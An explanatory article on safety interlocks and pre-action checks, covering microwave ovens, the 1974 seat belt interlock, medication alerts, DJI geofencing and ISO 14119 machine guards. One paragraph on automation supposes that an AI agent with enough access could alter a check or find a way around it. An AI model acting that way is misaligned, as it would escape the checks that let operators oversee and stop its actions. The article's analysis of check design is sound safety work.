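# Safety Interlocks and Pre-Action Checks: When to Block, When to Warn, and What Operators Must See

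## What interlocks, lockouts and pre-action checks are

A safety interlock is a device or program that prevents an action until a stated condition holds. It is one kind of pre-action check, meaning any test that a person, mechanism or program makes after someone proposes an action and before it takes effect. Factories, cars, aircraft, hospitals and computer systems use such checks.

Most people know the interlock on a microwave oven, which stops the microwaves when the door opens and keeps them off while it stays open. U.S. law requires this for ovens built after October 6, 1971. *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a safety interlock by its purpose, which is to keep the oven from generating microwaves while anyone can reach into the cavity.

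### The four parts of an interlock

Every interlock senses some condition. In a microwave oven, small snap-action switches usually sense whether the door latch is fully engaged, as Robert Britain explained in *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector* and other letters to manufacturers for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The switches do not detect microwaves or hands, so the door's position is only a proxy for danger and can be wrong. A later FDA letter described old ovens that leaked radiation because their cavity walls had rusted through, a fault that a door switch cannot detect.

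The logic is the rule that turns the sensor's reading into a decision, and in the oven it is mostly wiring. The federal standard requires at least two interlocks, and no single component failure may disable all of them. If a required interlock fails, a circuit called a monitor must disable the oven until someone repairs it. In a common design, opening the door closes a short circuit across the supply, which blows the fuse if the interlocks are still carrying current.

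An interlock can also require actions to happen in a set order. American cars of model year 1974 had a seat belt interlock that let the engine start only if the driver sat down first and then fastened the belt, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The order mattered because owners of earlier cars had silenced the belt buzzer by leaving the belt fastened and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it would not retract.

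The interlock then has to block the action. In the oven, open switch contacts cut the power to the magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves. The rule for cabinet X-ray machines in the Code of Federal Regulations is stricter. Opening a door must physically disconnect the supply to the high-voltage generator, and the disconnection may not depend on any moving part except the door itself. After shutting the door, the operator has to use a control to restart the X-rays. Factory machines also have interlocking devices on their guards. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2025) describes these devices as stopping the hazardous parts from working, usually when the guard is open.

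The remaining part is the indication to the user, which is weak in the oven. The standard prescribes the exact wording of warning labels but does not require a lamp or display to show whether the interlocks work. People rely on the light and the sound, but the State of Oregon notes that many ovens keep making a noise after the door opens, so the sound is a poor guide.

### Terms

Engineers, doctors and programmers often use different words for the same thing, and they sometimes disagree about what a word means. The definitions below apply in all three fields.

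| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action check | A test between the proposal of an action and its effect | A pharmacist reads a prescription before handing over the drug. |
| Interlock | A device or program that makes one action impossible until a stated condition holds | An automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. |
| Lockout | Holding a machine or control in a safe state with a lock that only authorised people can remove | A mechanic padlocks a circuit breaker in the off position before reaching into a conveyor. |
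| Block (in medicine, a hard stop) | The check stops the action | The engine of a 1974 car does not start while the driver's belt hangs unused. |
| Warning (in medicine, a soft stop) | The check tells the operator of the danger but lets the action go ahead | A buzzer sounds in a 1973 car, and the unbelted driver pulls away. |
| False block | The check stops an action that was safe or needed | A belt interlock keeps a car from starting while its driver is trying to escape a fire. |
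| Miss | The check lets through an action that it exists to stop | An oven heats with its door open because a stray wire carries current around the switches. |
| Bypass | Taking a check out of service while the system keeps running | A technician wires around a guard switch so that a press runs with the guard open. |
| Override | A designed and authorised way to carry out one blocked action | A button under the hood allows one start with the belts unfastened. |
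| Fail closed | A check that has itself failed blocks everything | An oven with a faulty door switch stays dead until a technician repairs it. |
| Fail open | A check that has itself failed lets everything through | An oven whose door switches and monitor have all failed heats with the door open. |

The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" can be confusing around electrical equipment. If the contacts of a door switch weld together, an electrician would say the switch is stuck closed. As a safety check, however, it has failed open, because current flows even when the door is open.

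Overrides and bypasses are also easy to confuse, partly because manufacturers mix up the terms. Driving Vision News calls the button under the hood of the 1974 cars a bypass button, but it was an override, because it allowed one start and left the interlock in service. Some owners cut the interlock's wires, which was a bypass and, because it was unauthorised, also a defeat. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, covers overrides in its clauses on escape, auxiliary and emergency releases, and has a separate chapter on designing machines so that people have less motive to defeat the interlock.

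Some drivers fear false blocks. In *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders, a gearshift interlock...*, Kidd and Singer (2019) asked people about several seat belt reminders and interlocks after a short trial. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019), participants worried that an interlock could keep them from driving in an emergency, or that a car with limited functions could be more likely to crash, but they did not raise these worries about reminders.

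### Forcing functions and instructions

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Donald Norman (2013) describes interlocks as a type of forcing function, a physical constraint that prevents a person from going on to the next step until they have completed the one before it. His simplest example is a car that does not start without its key, or the card or phone that has replaced the key.

Norman distinguishes three kinds. An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order, as when a car's transmission stays in Park until the driver presses the brake pedal. A lock-in prevents someone from ending an operation too early. His example is the message that appears when a user tries to close a program without saving. A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. Examples are the pin in a fire extinguisher and the gate across the stairs at ground level in many American public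 buildings, which is there so that people running down from a fire do not continue into the basement and get trapped.

His lockout is broader than the industrial one. In OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the American workplace standard for servicing machinery, lockout means a lock on a breaker, valve or similar device that keeps the machine from operating until an authorised person removes the lock. An interlock, by contrast, allows the action automatically once its condition is met.

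Norman's scheme also sorts devices by what they restrict, but doesn't specify how strongly they restrict it. The stair gate and the message about unsaved work are both closer to a warning than to a block. The gate is not locked, and Norman admires it because it restrains people enough to make them notice that they are leaving the ground floor, but hinders ordinary use so little that nobody props it open. The message lets the user discard everything with one more click.

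An instruction works differently from any of these. "Press the brake before you shift" protects only a driver who has read it, remembers it and chooses to comply each time. The brake interlock depends only on the mechanism working. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico course for health workers, traces this interlock to accidents in the 1980s in which Audi cars lurched forward or backward as drivers shifted out of Park. The same difference exists in industrial safety between a lock and a tag. A "Do Not Operate" tag hangs where the lock would go, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that the tag is only a warning, restrains nothing, and can give a false sense of security.

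The same check can either warn or block. In the hospital study *Use of a Computerized Forcing Function Improves Performance in Ordering Restraints*, physicians received computer reminders to renew or discontinue patient restraint orders before the orders expired. For the first six months, they could acknowledge a reminder and carry on. After that, the reminder became a forcing function, and the system denied them access to the computer until they dealt with it.

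Seat belt use in American cars of the 1970s was much higher with an interlock than with a warning, according to figures collected by the Transportation Research Board. Cars of model year 1973 had a buzzer and a light, while the 1974 cars had the starter interlock. Robertson (1975) observed drivers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas and found that 28 percent wore a belt in the 1973 cars and 59 percent in the 1974 cars. A federal study in 19 cities found about 28 and 67 percent. Drivers were not randomly assigned to cars, but a gap that large is hard to explain by who bought which model.

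An earlier federal study of rental cars found no statistically significant difference between the interlock and two reminder systems. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock, and on 49 and 51 percent of trips with the reminders. The Board points out that renters are less likely than owners to disable a device in the car. The interlock may therefore have done better in private cars largely because it was harder to disable than a buzzer, and less because it forced drivers to buckle up. Even so, many owners eventually disconnected or circumvented it, and belt use declined again.

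### Three design questions

The designer of a check has to decide whether it should block an action or only warn about it. That choice depends largely on how much harm a false block would do compared with an ignored warning. The designer also has to decide what the operator can see. State visibility here means showing whether the check is currently holding something back, and whether it is working or someone has bypassed it. The designer also has to consider how easily people or programs can skip the check, because an easily skipped check protects only against those who don't try to get around it.

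The oven's interlocks rarely fail to block, though the FDA letters record some cases. In one oven, a bare connector came loose, touched the neighbouring terminal and welded itself there, so current bypassed every interlock. After the manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, Britain and his colleagues concluded that the case was isolated. In another case, a laboratory worker used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals, and the vapours destroyed both interlock switches and the monitor. Two interlocks and a monitor guard well against one part breaking, but much less well against a single cause that affects all three.

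The oven's interlocks are also hard for users to bypass. The standard requires at least one interlock to be out of reach of any part of the body and of any object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres. To count as concealed, a magnetic interlock must not be operable by a test magnet strong enough to lift 4.5 kilograms. However, FDA testers found a few models in which a repair technician could adjust a safety switch into a permanently unsafe position.

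But the user can see almost none of this. Microwaves are invisible, and the fan may run whether or not the magnetron has stopped. FDA's *Microwave Ovens* mentions reports of ovens that appear to stay on with the door open, and says their owners cannot be certain that no radiation is coming out. The agency advises them to stop using the oven. In some of these cases the interlock may have worked correctly, but the user could not have known.

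An engineer could change any one of these properties without changing the others. A lamp that showed the condition of the interlocks would make them visible without making them block any better. Replacing the power cut-off with a loud buzzer would turn the block into a warning that a user could still hear and could not easily silence. If every switch were at the front of the door frame, the interlocks would still cut the power when a careful cook opened the door, but a child could hold the switches down with a few fingers. A single design decision can still affect two of the properties. For example, hiding the switch keeps fingers away from it but also puts it out of sight of the person it protects.

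Automation makes these issues more pressing. A person opens an oven door a few times a day and is standing in front of it, but a computer can issue commands faster than anyone can read them, so a warning to a human supervisor may arrive after the action has taken effect, or among hundreds of others. Commands may also come from an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. The agent works on outside systems through structured commands called tool calls, which can delete a file or send a payment. A warning in the agent's input may not change what it does next, and the person who needs to see the state of the check is no longer the one giving the commands. The oven's designers had to keep out fingers and sticks, but an agent with enough access to a computer may be able to alter the check or find a way around it. Security engineers therefore want every command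 to pass through the check, a principle called complete mediation.

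## When a check should block and when it should warn

Whether a check should block or only warn depends on how often it is right, how bad the harm it is meant to prevent would be, how much harm a false block does, and how people respond to warnings. A simple expected-cost model shows how these factors trade off. Its numbers are arbitrary, so it illustrates the reasoning but cannot settle a real case.

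### The cost of allowing, blocking and warning

Suppose a check has flagged an action. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. A warning stops a harmful action with probability h and a harmless one with probability w, and it costs k in time and attention whenever it appears. The average cost per flagged action is then:

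- Allow: pL
- Block: (1 − p)C
- Warn: p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)wC + k

The first term for the warning is the harm done when people proceed despite it. The second is the loss when people abandon actions that were fine. The table uses p = 0.02, C = 5, w = 0.03 and k = 0.1.

| Loss (L) | Chance that a warning stops a harmful action (h) | Allow | Block | Warn | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 4.9 | 10.25 | Block |
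| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.9 | 1.25 | Warn |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.9 | 2.05 | Allow |

In the first row, 49 of every 50 blocks are false, but blocking is still the best choice because the one correct block prevents such a large loss. So a high rate of false blocks doesn't by itself show that a check shouldn't block. In the last row, the warning is slightly worse than having no check, because everyone has to read it and people rarely obey it.

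With h at 0.5, a warning is the best option for any loss between about 25 and 465. With h at 0.1, that range shrinks to between about 124 and 258, so a warning that people mostly ignore is worth having only in a narrow set of cases. It is better to allow the action without a warning when the loss is below that range and to block the action when the loss is above it.

The model assumes that nobody gets around the block, which is often false. If half of the users in the first row defeated the block with no added cost, its average cost would rise from 4.9 to 12.45, which is higher than the warning's. The two average costs are equal when about 35 percent of users defeat the block. The model also treats h as fixed, but h probably depends on how many warnings people see and how many of those are right.

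### Rare dangers and false alarms

The chance p is often much lower than a check's accuracy suggests. For example, a check might flag 99 percent of dangerous actions (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of safe ones (its false alarm rate). If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the check flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe actions, so only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right, or about 1 percent.

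Detecting every dangerous action would add only one correct flag to that total, because dangerous actions are so rare (the base-rate problem). To make half of the flags correct, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000 safe actions. If such a check blocked actions, it would stop about 100 safe ones for every dangerous one, so it would be better than no check only if a dangerous action does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false block.

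If the check warns instead, its users see about 100 false warnings for every true one, and they are likely to get used to overriding them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could have prevented harm. The low p then lowers h as well. The same could happen to anyone who answers a long run of mostly needless prompts, including a person who approves an AI agent's commands.

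### What clinicians do with medication alerts

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors order drugs through software that can check each order against the patient's record. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. At one academic medical centre it describes, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92 percent as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 percent fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

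A single alert takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system in which 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' work, or about five seconds each. Needless alerts probably do more harm by making people less likely to read the next one. The evidence for this is suggestive but not very strong. In a study of British hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, as *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* points out, so it cannot establish that the number of alerts was the cause.

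Overriding an alert can be a reasonable decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert that appeared only when a patient's genetic test suggested that the body would break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. They overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 37 of 949, about 4 percent, for all other patients. Clinicians probably saw earlier use as a sign that the patient tolerated the drug, though the counts do not show whether they were right. They seem to have weighed the alert against what they knew about the patient, which a block would have prevented.

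Alerts can also help even when people override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patients' outcomes reported a benefit there too. This fits the cost model, where, with a loss of 100, the warning in the table is worthwhile once it stops about one harmful action in eight.

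### A randomised trial of a stronger stop

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) noted in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* that drug-interaction alerts had produced only modest results because prescribers responded to so few of them. In a separate trial published the same year, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something much closer to a block. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking both makes bleeding complications much more likely, and Strom called the pair one of the very few drug interactions that "have been shown to matter".

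Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes software that blocked an order for the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this system or to the existing procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert.

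Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2 percent of the alerts with the nearly hard stop (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent in the control group (20 of 148). Few changes to an alert have had so large an effect. Because the researchers assigned clinicians at random, differences between the clinicians are unlikely to explain it.

After six months, however, the university's ethics board ended the trial. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had not received a drug when they needed it, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine wrote that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

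The four known delays amount to about one for every 28 of the 111 prevented orders. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 111 patients would otherwise have had a serious bleed, which these counts do not show. The measure of success also has a weakness, because the researchers would have counted a desired response even if a clinician gave up on a combination that the patient needed. In the model's terms, the 57.2 percent mixes h with w, and the delays are only the part of w that somebody noticed. A harder stop probably raises both h and w.

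The ethics board had first rejected the study because its members thought the stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave the control group with the pharmacist's check. After the study, two of the university's hospitals went back to a version of that check, in which an order for both drugs triggers a phone call about whether to change the prescription. About 300 of their patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

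### Mixing blocks and warnings

Many hospitals use alerts of different strengths. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, the warnings 54.2 percent and the reminders 1 percent. Only about 3 percent of the nearly 124,000 alerts were mandatory.

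This study was retrospective, and the hospital presumably gave its strongest alerts to the clearest dangers, so prescribers might have heeded many of them as warnings too. The reminders are easier to interpret because clinicians disregarded 99 percent of more than 52,000 of them, which makes it hard to see what they achieved beyond adding to the number of messages. The study still recommends keeping reminders for low-risk problems and mandatory alerts for contraindications (cases where a patient should not have the drug at all).

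Broader reviews of hard stops leave the main question open. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* separates alerts that interrupt the clinician from restrictive stops, and also covers hospitals that removed a test from the ordering menu. In every study of such removals, clinicians ordered fewer laboratory tests and spending fell. But removing an option nearly always reduces its use, and neither result shows whether some patients went without a test they needed. Strom's trial is valuable because it included monitoring for that kind of harm.

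*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that a clinician can release by consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The person consulted can judge whether the order is an exception, and if they answer quickly, a false block ends sooner.

### The repeal of the seat belt interlock

The 1974 starter interlock had roughly doubled belt use, but Congress ended the requirement after about a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had intended the interlock as a stopgap until air bags or automatic belts were ready. The agency did little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study funded by the agency, the comparison of rental cars. In that study, a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the device in their own cars.

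The interlock also blocked many harmless actions, such as idling the engine or moving the car slowly without a belt. Any one trip is very unlikely to end in a crash, so p was tiny even though L was enormous. A regulator adds up the lives saved over billions of trips, while a driver mostly notices a car that will not start, and both can be reasoning correctly about the consequences they see.

After numerous complaints, Congress passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* that October. The act barred any federal safety standard from requiring a belt interlock or accepting one as a way to comply. The same clause barred buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress thus removed both the block and the most obvious stronger warning that could have replaced it. The act also prohibited dealers and repair shops from disabling required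 safety equipment, except interlocks and belt buzzers.

Officials knew this would reduce safety somewhat. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the file prepared for President Ford, includes a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The Board did not favour the section on belts and wrote of a "loss of safety benefit", but thought the rest of the bill outweighed that loss. The Department of Transportation called the section the most favourable compromise it could get.

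The replacement was a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, and it seems to have had no effect. In a federal study of 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. The most effective system in the study added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and required drivers to sit and buckle in the same order as the 1974 interlock did. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the choice of four to eight seconds.

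Observed seat belt use rose without a block, from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992, as most states passed laws requiring drivers to wear belts. The Transportation Research Board credits those laws with much of the gain. It concludes from the interlock that a device can be so intrusive that people disable it, avoid buying it or get it repealed, and that its actual effect may then fall to zero, however many lives it could have saved.

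American law still reflects the episode. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* bars federal standards from requiring a belt interlock. A 2012 amendment allowed standards to accept one and removed the eight-second limit on buzzers. NHTSA used this freedom in a January 2025 rule that requires longer warnings for the front seats and new ones for the rear seats, and it estimated that the rule would save about 50 lives a year. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed the compliance date for most manufacturers to September 2028, after car makers asked for more time to redesign and test their systems.

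Drivers appear to prefer stronger seat belt reminders to ignition interlocks. In Kidd and Singer's study, more than 80 percent of participants favoured stronger reminders and 32 percent favoured an interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

### DJI's change from blocked zones to warnings

DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, made a similar change without any public revolt. Under the geofencing it introduced in 2013, the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas such as airports, and if it was in or near one, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter (Fortune, 2015). On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its own map for the United States with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data and turned the former no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can fly on.

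DJI (2025) gave several reasons for the change. When it created the system, consumer drones were new and there were few rules for them, so a voluntary safeguard filled a gap. Since then, aviation authorities have published their own maps and enforce their own rules. Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, has made it easier to trace pilots who break them. DJI also cited the principle that the operator bears final responsibility, and noted that it had already made the change in several European countries during 2024. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) said the change makes the pilot fully responsible for safety and any violations.

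The main objection is that the threat of punishment works only on pilots who can be identified. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) reported that pilots can switch off Remote ID on DJI models under 250 grams, which also lost their geofence. In the week before the change, a DJI drone of that size had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, damaging its wing and grounding it temporarily. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) said the collision raised doubts about whether some pilots can follow the rules.

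The collision happened while the old system was still in use, so it does not show that warnings do worse. It does show that some pilots fly where they shouldn't, and that the geofence did not keep this one out. DJI's announcement contained no figures on how often drones entered restricted areas under either system, so it is hard to judge how the change has affected safety.

DJI's argument about enforcement is still reasonable up to a point, because penalties can deter a careless or impatient pilot who ignores the alert. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes, which DJI originally built the geofence to prevent. If a pilot misreads a warning near an airport, a fine afterwards comes too late to protect the aircraft.

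### Conditions that favour a block or a warning

A block is most useful when the harm is irreversible. If a block stops a safe action, the operator can usually try again later, but nobody can undo a death or restore data that had no backup. This difference can justify a block even when most of the actions it stops are safe, as in the first row of the table.

The check must also be able to sense the condition that matters. A sensor can detect whether an oven door is open, and nobody has a good reason to heat food with it open. The software in Strom's trial could detect just as reliably that a patient had orders for both drugs, but whether the patient needed both was a medical judgement. A drone's GPS receiver gives its position, but the legality of the flight may depend on whether the pilot has FAA permission. When a check senses only a stand-in for the danger, a block stops the action whenever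 the stand-in is present, even if the danger is not.

Another condition for blocking is that it must be safe to wait. Food can stay in a switched-off oven until someone shuts the door, but an infection continues to develop while a doctor tries to get a blocked order through. A false block of an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help to slow the plane after landing, happens when the pilots have very little time to fix it. If waiting is dangerous, C may be as large as L, and the case for blocking is much weaker.

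A warning is better than a block when the operator knows something the check cannot detect, when people can correct the harm afterwards, or when delay could do as much damage as the action. It is also better when so many people would bypass a block that it would protect few of them. But the warning has to be right often enough for people to keep reading it. If it isn't, the designer should first try to reduce the false alarms, and if that fails, consider removing the warning, since it may be distracting people from other warnings.

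For actions that are usually dangerous but occasionally necessary, a block with an override may be better than a warning or an absolute block. If the override takes one click, people will treat the block as another warning, but if it takes too much effort, some will give up on necessary actions, as seems to have happened in Strom's trial. A call from a pharmacist also takes effort, but the pharmacist can find out why the patient needs both drugs and let the order through.

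## Physical interlocks and lockout procedures

Most dangerous factory machines clearly need a block rather than a warning. The harder problems are making the block reliable and protecting the people who have to work inside the machine.

### How a guard interlock stops a machine

A press can be guarded by a hinged gate, with a cam on the hinge that turns with the gate and a position switch beside the cam that is connected to the machine's control system. ISO calls a part like the cam an actuator because it passes on whether the guard is closed. When someone opens the gate, the cam pushes in the switch's plunger, the electrical contacts separate, and the control system stops the press. Closing the gate allows the press to run again, but the operator still has to start it.

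In a good gate interlock switch, opening the gate forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, which is called direct opening action. In a simpler switch, a spring separates them. If a current surge has welded the contacts together, the spring may be too weak to part them, and the press keeps running with the gate open. With direct opening, the force of the person pulling on the gate breaks the weld.

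The wiring should also fail closed. Engineers normally arrange the circuit so that current flows only while the gate is shut, and the machine can run only while current flows. A broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply then stops the machine, just as an open gate would. If the switch sent current only when the gate opened, a broken wire would disable the interlock, and nobody would notice until someone opened the gate and the machine kept running. The safer arrangement causes some false blocks, since any bad connection stops production, but each one reveals a fault that needs repair.

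One switch is still not enough for a dangerous machine. If the cam works loose, it no longer pushes the plunger in when the gate opens, and the switch keeps signalling that the gate is closed. Designers often add a second switch that works the opposite way. The closed gate holds its plunger in, and a spring pushes the plunger out when the gate opens. This switch still detects an open gate if the cam on the first comes loose, and the first still works if the second's spring breaks.

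The control system compares the signals from the two channels. If one indicates an open gate and the other a closed one for more than a moment, the system stops the machine and prevents a restart until someone deals with the fault. Without the comparison, the first failure could go unnoticed for years, leaving the machine dependent on one switch. Comparing channels also catches some wiring faults, such as a short circuit that keeps current flowing in one channel after its switch has opened. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, relied on software where earlier models also had hardware interlocks.

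### Guard locking and people inside the machine

Cutting the power does not help much if the machine takes a long time to stop. The companion standard on where to place safeguards, ISO 13855, has a formula for the distance needed between a safeguard and the danger. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, the 2024 edition gives it as:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

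S is the distance, K is a person's approach speed (1,600 or 2,000 millimetres per second, depending on the application), and T is the system's response time. The other two terms allow for how far someone can reach past the safeguard and for things like measurement error and brake wear. At the lower speed, a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds needs 32 centimetres for the first term (K × T) alone. A saw blade that coasts for five seconds would need eight metres, and few factories have that much space to spare.

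The usual solution is guard locking, in which a bolt or magnet holds the gate shut. As ISO defines it, the machine cannot run until the gate is closed and locked, and the gate stays locked until the hazardous functions no longer pose a risk. A speed sensor can release the lock once the blade has stopped, or a timer can release it after a fixed delay. The timer is simpler, but it doesn't detect whether the blade has stopped, so if the brake is worn, the gate may unlock while the blade is still turning.

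If the lock needs power to open, a power failure keeps the gate shut while the blade coasts, but it could also trap someone inside. If the lock needs power to stay locked, the gate may open before the blade stops. The ISO standard therefore has separate clauses for an escape release for people inside, an emergency release for rescuers outside, and an auxiliary release for when the lock has failed.

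A simple interlock senses only whether the gate is closed. This is a serious weakness on large machines and robot cells, where a person can walk through the gate. If a technician goes in to free a jammed part and a colleague shuts the gate and presses start, the interlock lets the machine run with the technician inside. ISO 14119 calls this situation whole body access. Pilz, which makes safety gates and helped to develop the standard, says in *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025) that these gates need a device such as a manual reset or a presence detector if the machine could start unexpectedly.

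A manual reset is a separate button that someone must press after closing the gate. Ideally, the button is placed where that person can see the whole danger area and where no one inside can reach it. The reset still depends on the person looking to see whether anyone is inside. A presence detector senses people directly, but it may have blind spots behind the machinery. It is more dependable to have the person who enters carry something the machine needs to restart, such as a key.

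### Device types and the 2024 edition

ISO 14119 sorts interlocking devices into five types. The first four differ in whether the actuator touches the switch and whether the actuator is coded, meaning it has a shape or signal that matches a particular switch.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact, uncoded actuator | A cam on a gate hinge |
| 2 | Mechanical contact, coded actuator | A shaped metal tongue that enters a slot in the switch |
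| 3 | No contact, uncoded actuator | A proximity switch |
| 4 | No contact, coded actuator | A radio-frequency (RFID) tag and its reader |
| 5 | Trapped key | A door lock that releases or holds a key |

The type numbers are not a safety ranking. A Type 1 hinge switch has no separate actuator for someone to copy, and it can be hard to reach if it sits inside the hinge. A Type 3 switch may respond to any suitable piece of metal, so a worker could defeat it by taping one in front of it.

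Coding makes such tricks harder. ISO calls a coded actuator low-level if it has 1 to 9 possible codes, medium-level if it has 10 to 1,000, and high-level if it has more than 1,000. If a manufacturer used all codes equally often, a randomly chosen spare would fit about one switch in nine with nine codes, and fewer than one in 1,000 with more than 1,000 codes. But coding doesn't stop a worker from unscrewing the correct actuator from the gate and leaving it in the switch. Workers defeat interlocks often enough that ISO treats removal with ordinary tools as foreseeable, along with the use of coins, tape, wire and spare actuators.

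ISO published the third edition in September 2024, replacing the 2013 edition. It defines the trapped key as a fifth type and adds detailed requirements for it, previously in a separate technical specification. It also adds test procedures and incorporates a technical report on fault masking, a problem that occurs when several gates share one pair of wires.

Suppose gates A and B are connected in series, and a short circuit keeps one of gate A's two channels closed. When someone opens gate A, only the other channel changes. The control system detects the mismatch, stops the machine and blocks a restart. Someone looking for the fault then opens and closes gate B, which works properly, so both channels open and close together. A simple controller may then clear the fault, even though the short circuit is still there. Gate A now depends on its one working channel, and if that channel fails too,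 the machine will run with the gate open. Connecting each gate separately avoids the problem but needs more wiring.

The new edition is in force in Europe, although its legal status there will soon change. CEN, the European standards organisation, published it as EN ISO 14119:2025 in March 2025, and a mainly editorial amendment followed in June 2026. In August 2026 IBF Solutions still doubted whether the European Union would list the standard in its Official Journal, because ISO and another standards body had gone to court over free access to such documents. Listing matters because a machine built to a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers.

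The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) ended that doubt on September 7, 2026, by listing the new edition and its amendment under the Machinery Directive. But the Commission's list will lapse on January 20, 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive.

The Regulation needs its own list. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from a meeting in April, describe the first such list as a priority still to come, and in August IBF Solutions thought the standard would probably appear on it with restrictions. According to the minutes, manufacturers of some categories of machinery can certify their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they have to involve an independent assessor.

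### How a trapped key forces the order of actions

A trapped-key system needs no wires between the power supply and the gate, because a person carries a key from one to the other. In a simple version for a walk-in machine, key A fits both the supply switch and the gate lock. Key B is a personnel key, which the worker keeps while inside.

1. While the machine runs, the supply switch holds key A and the gate lock holds key B. The gate is locked.
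2. The worker turns the supply off. Only then can key A come out, and the switch cannot go back on without it.
3. The worker puts key A into the gate lock and turns it, which frees key B.
4. Taking out key B unlocks the gate and traps key A. The worker goes in with key B.
5. After leaving, the worker closes the gate and returns key B to the lock, which bolts the gate and frees key A.
6. The worker takes key A back to the supply switch and turns the machine on.

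| Stage | Supply | Key A | Gate | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine running | On | Trapped in the supply switch | Locked | Trapped in the gate lock |
| Supply off | Off | With the worker | Locked | Trapped in the gate lock |
| Work inside | Off | Trapped in the gate lock | Open | With the worker |
| Gate closed again | Off | With the worker | Locked | Trapped in the gate lock |

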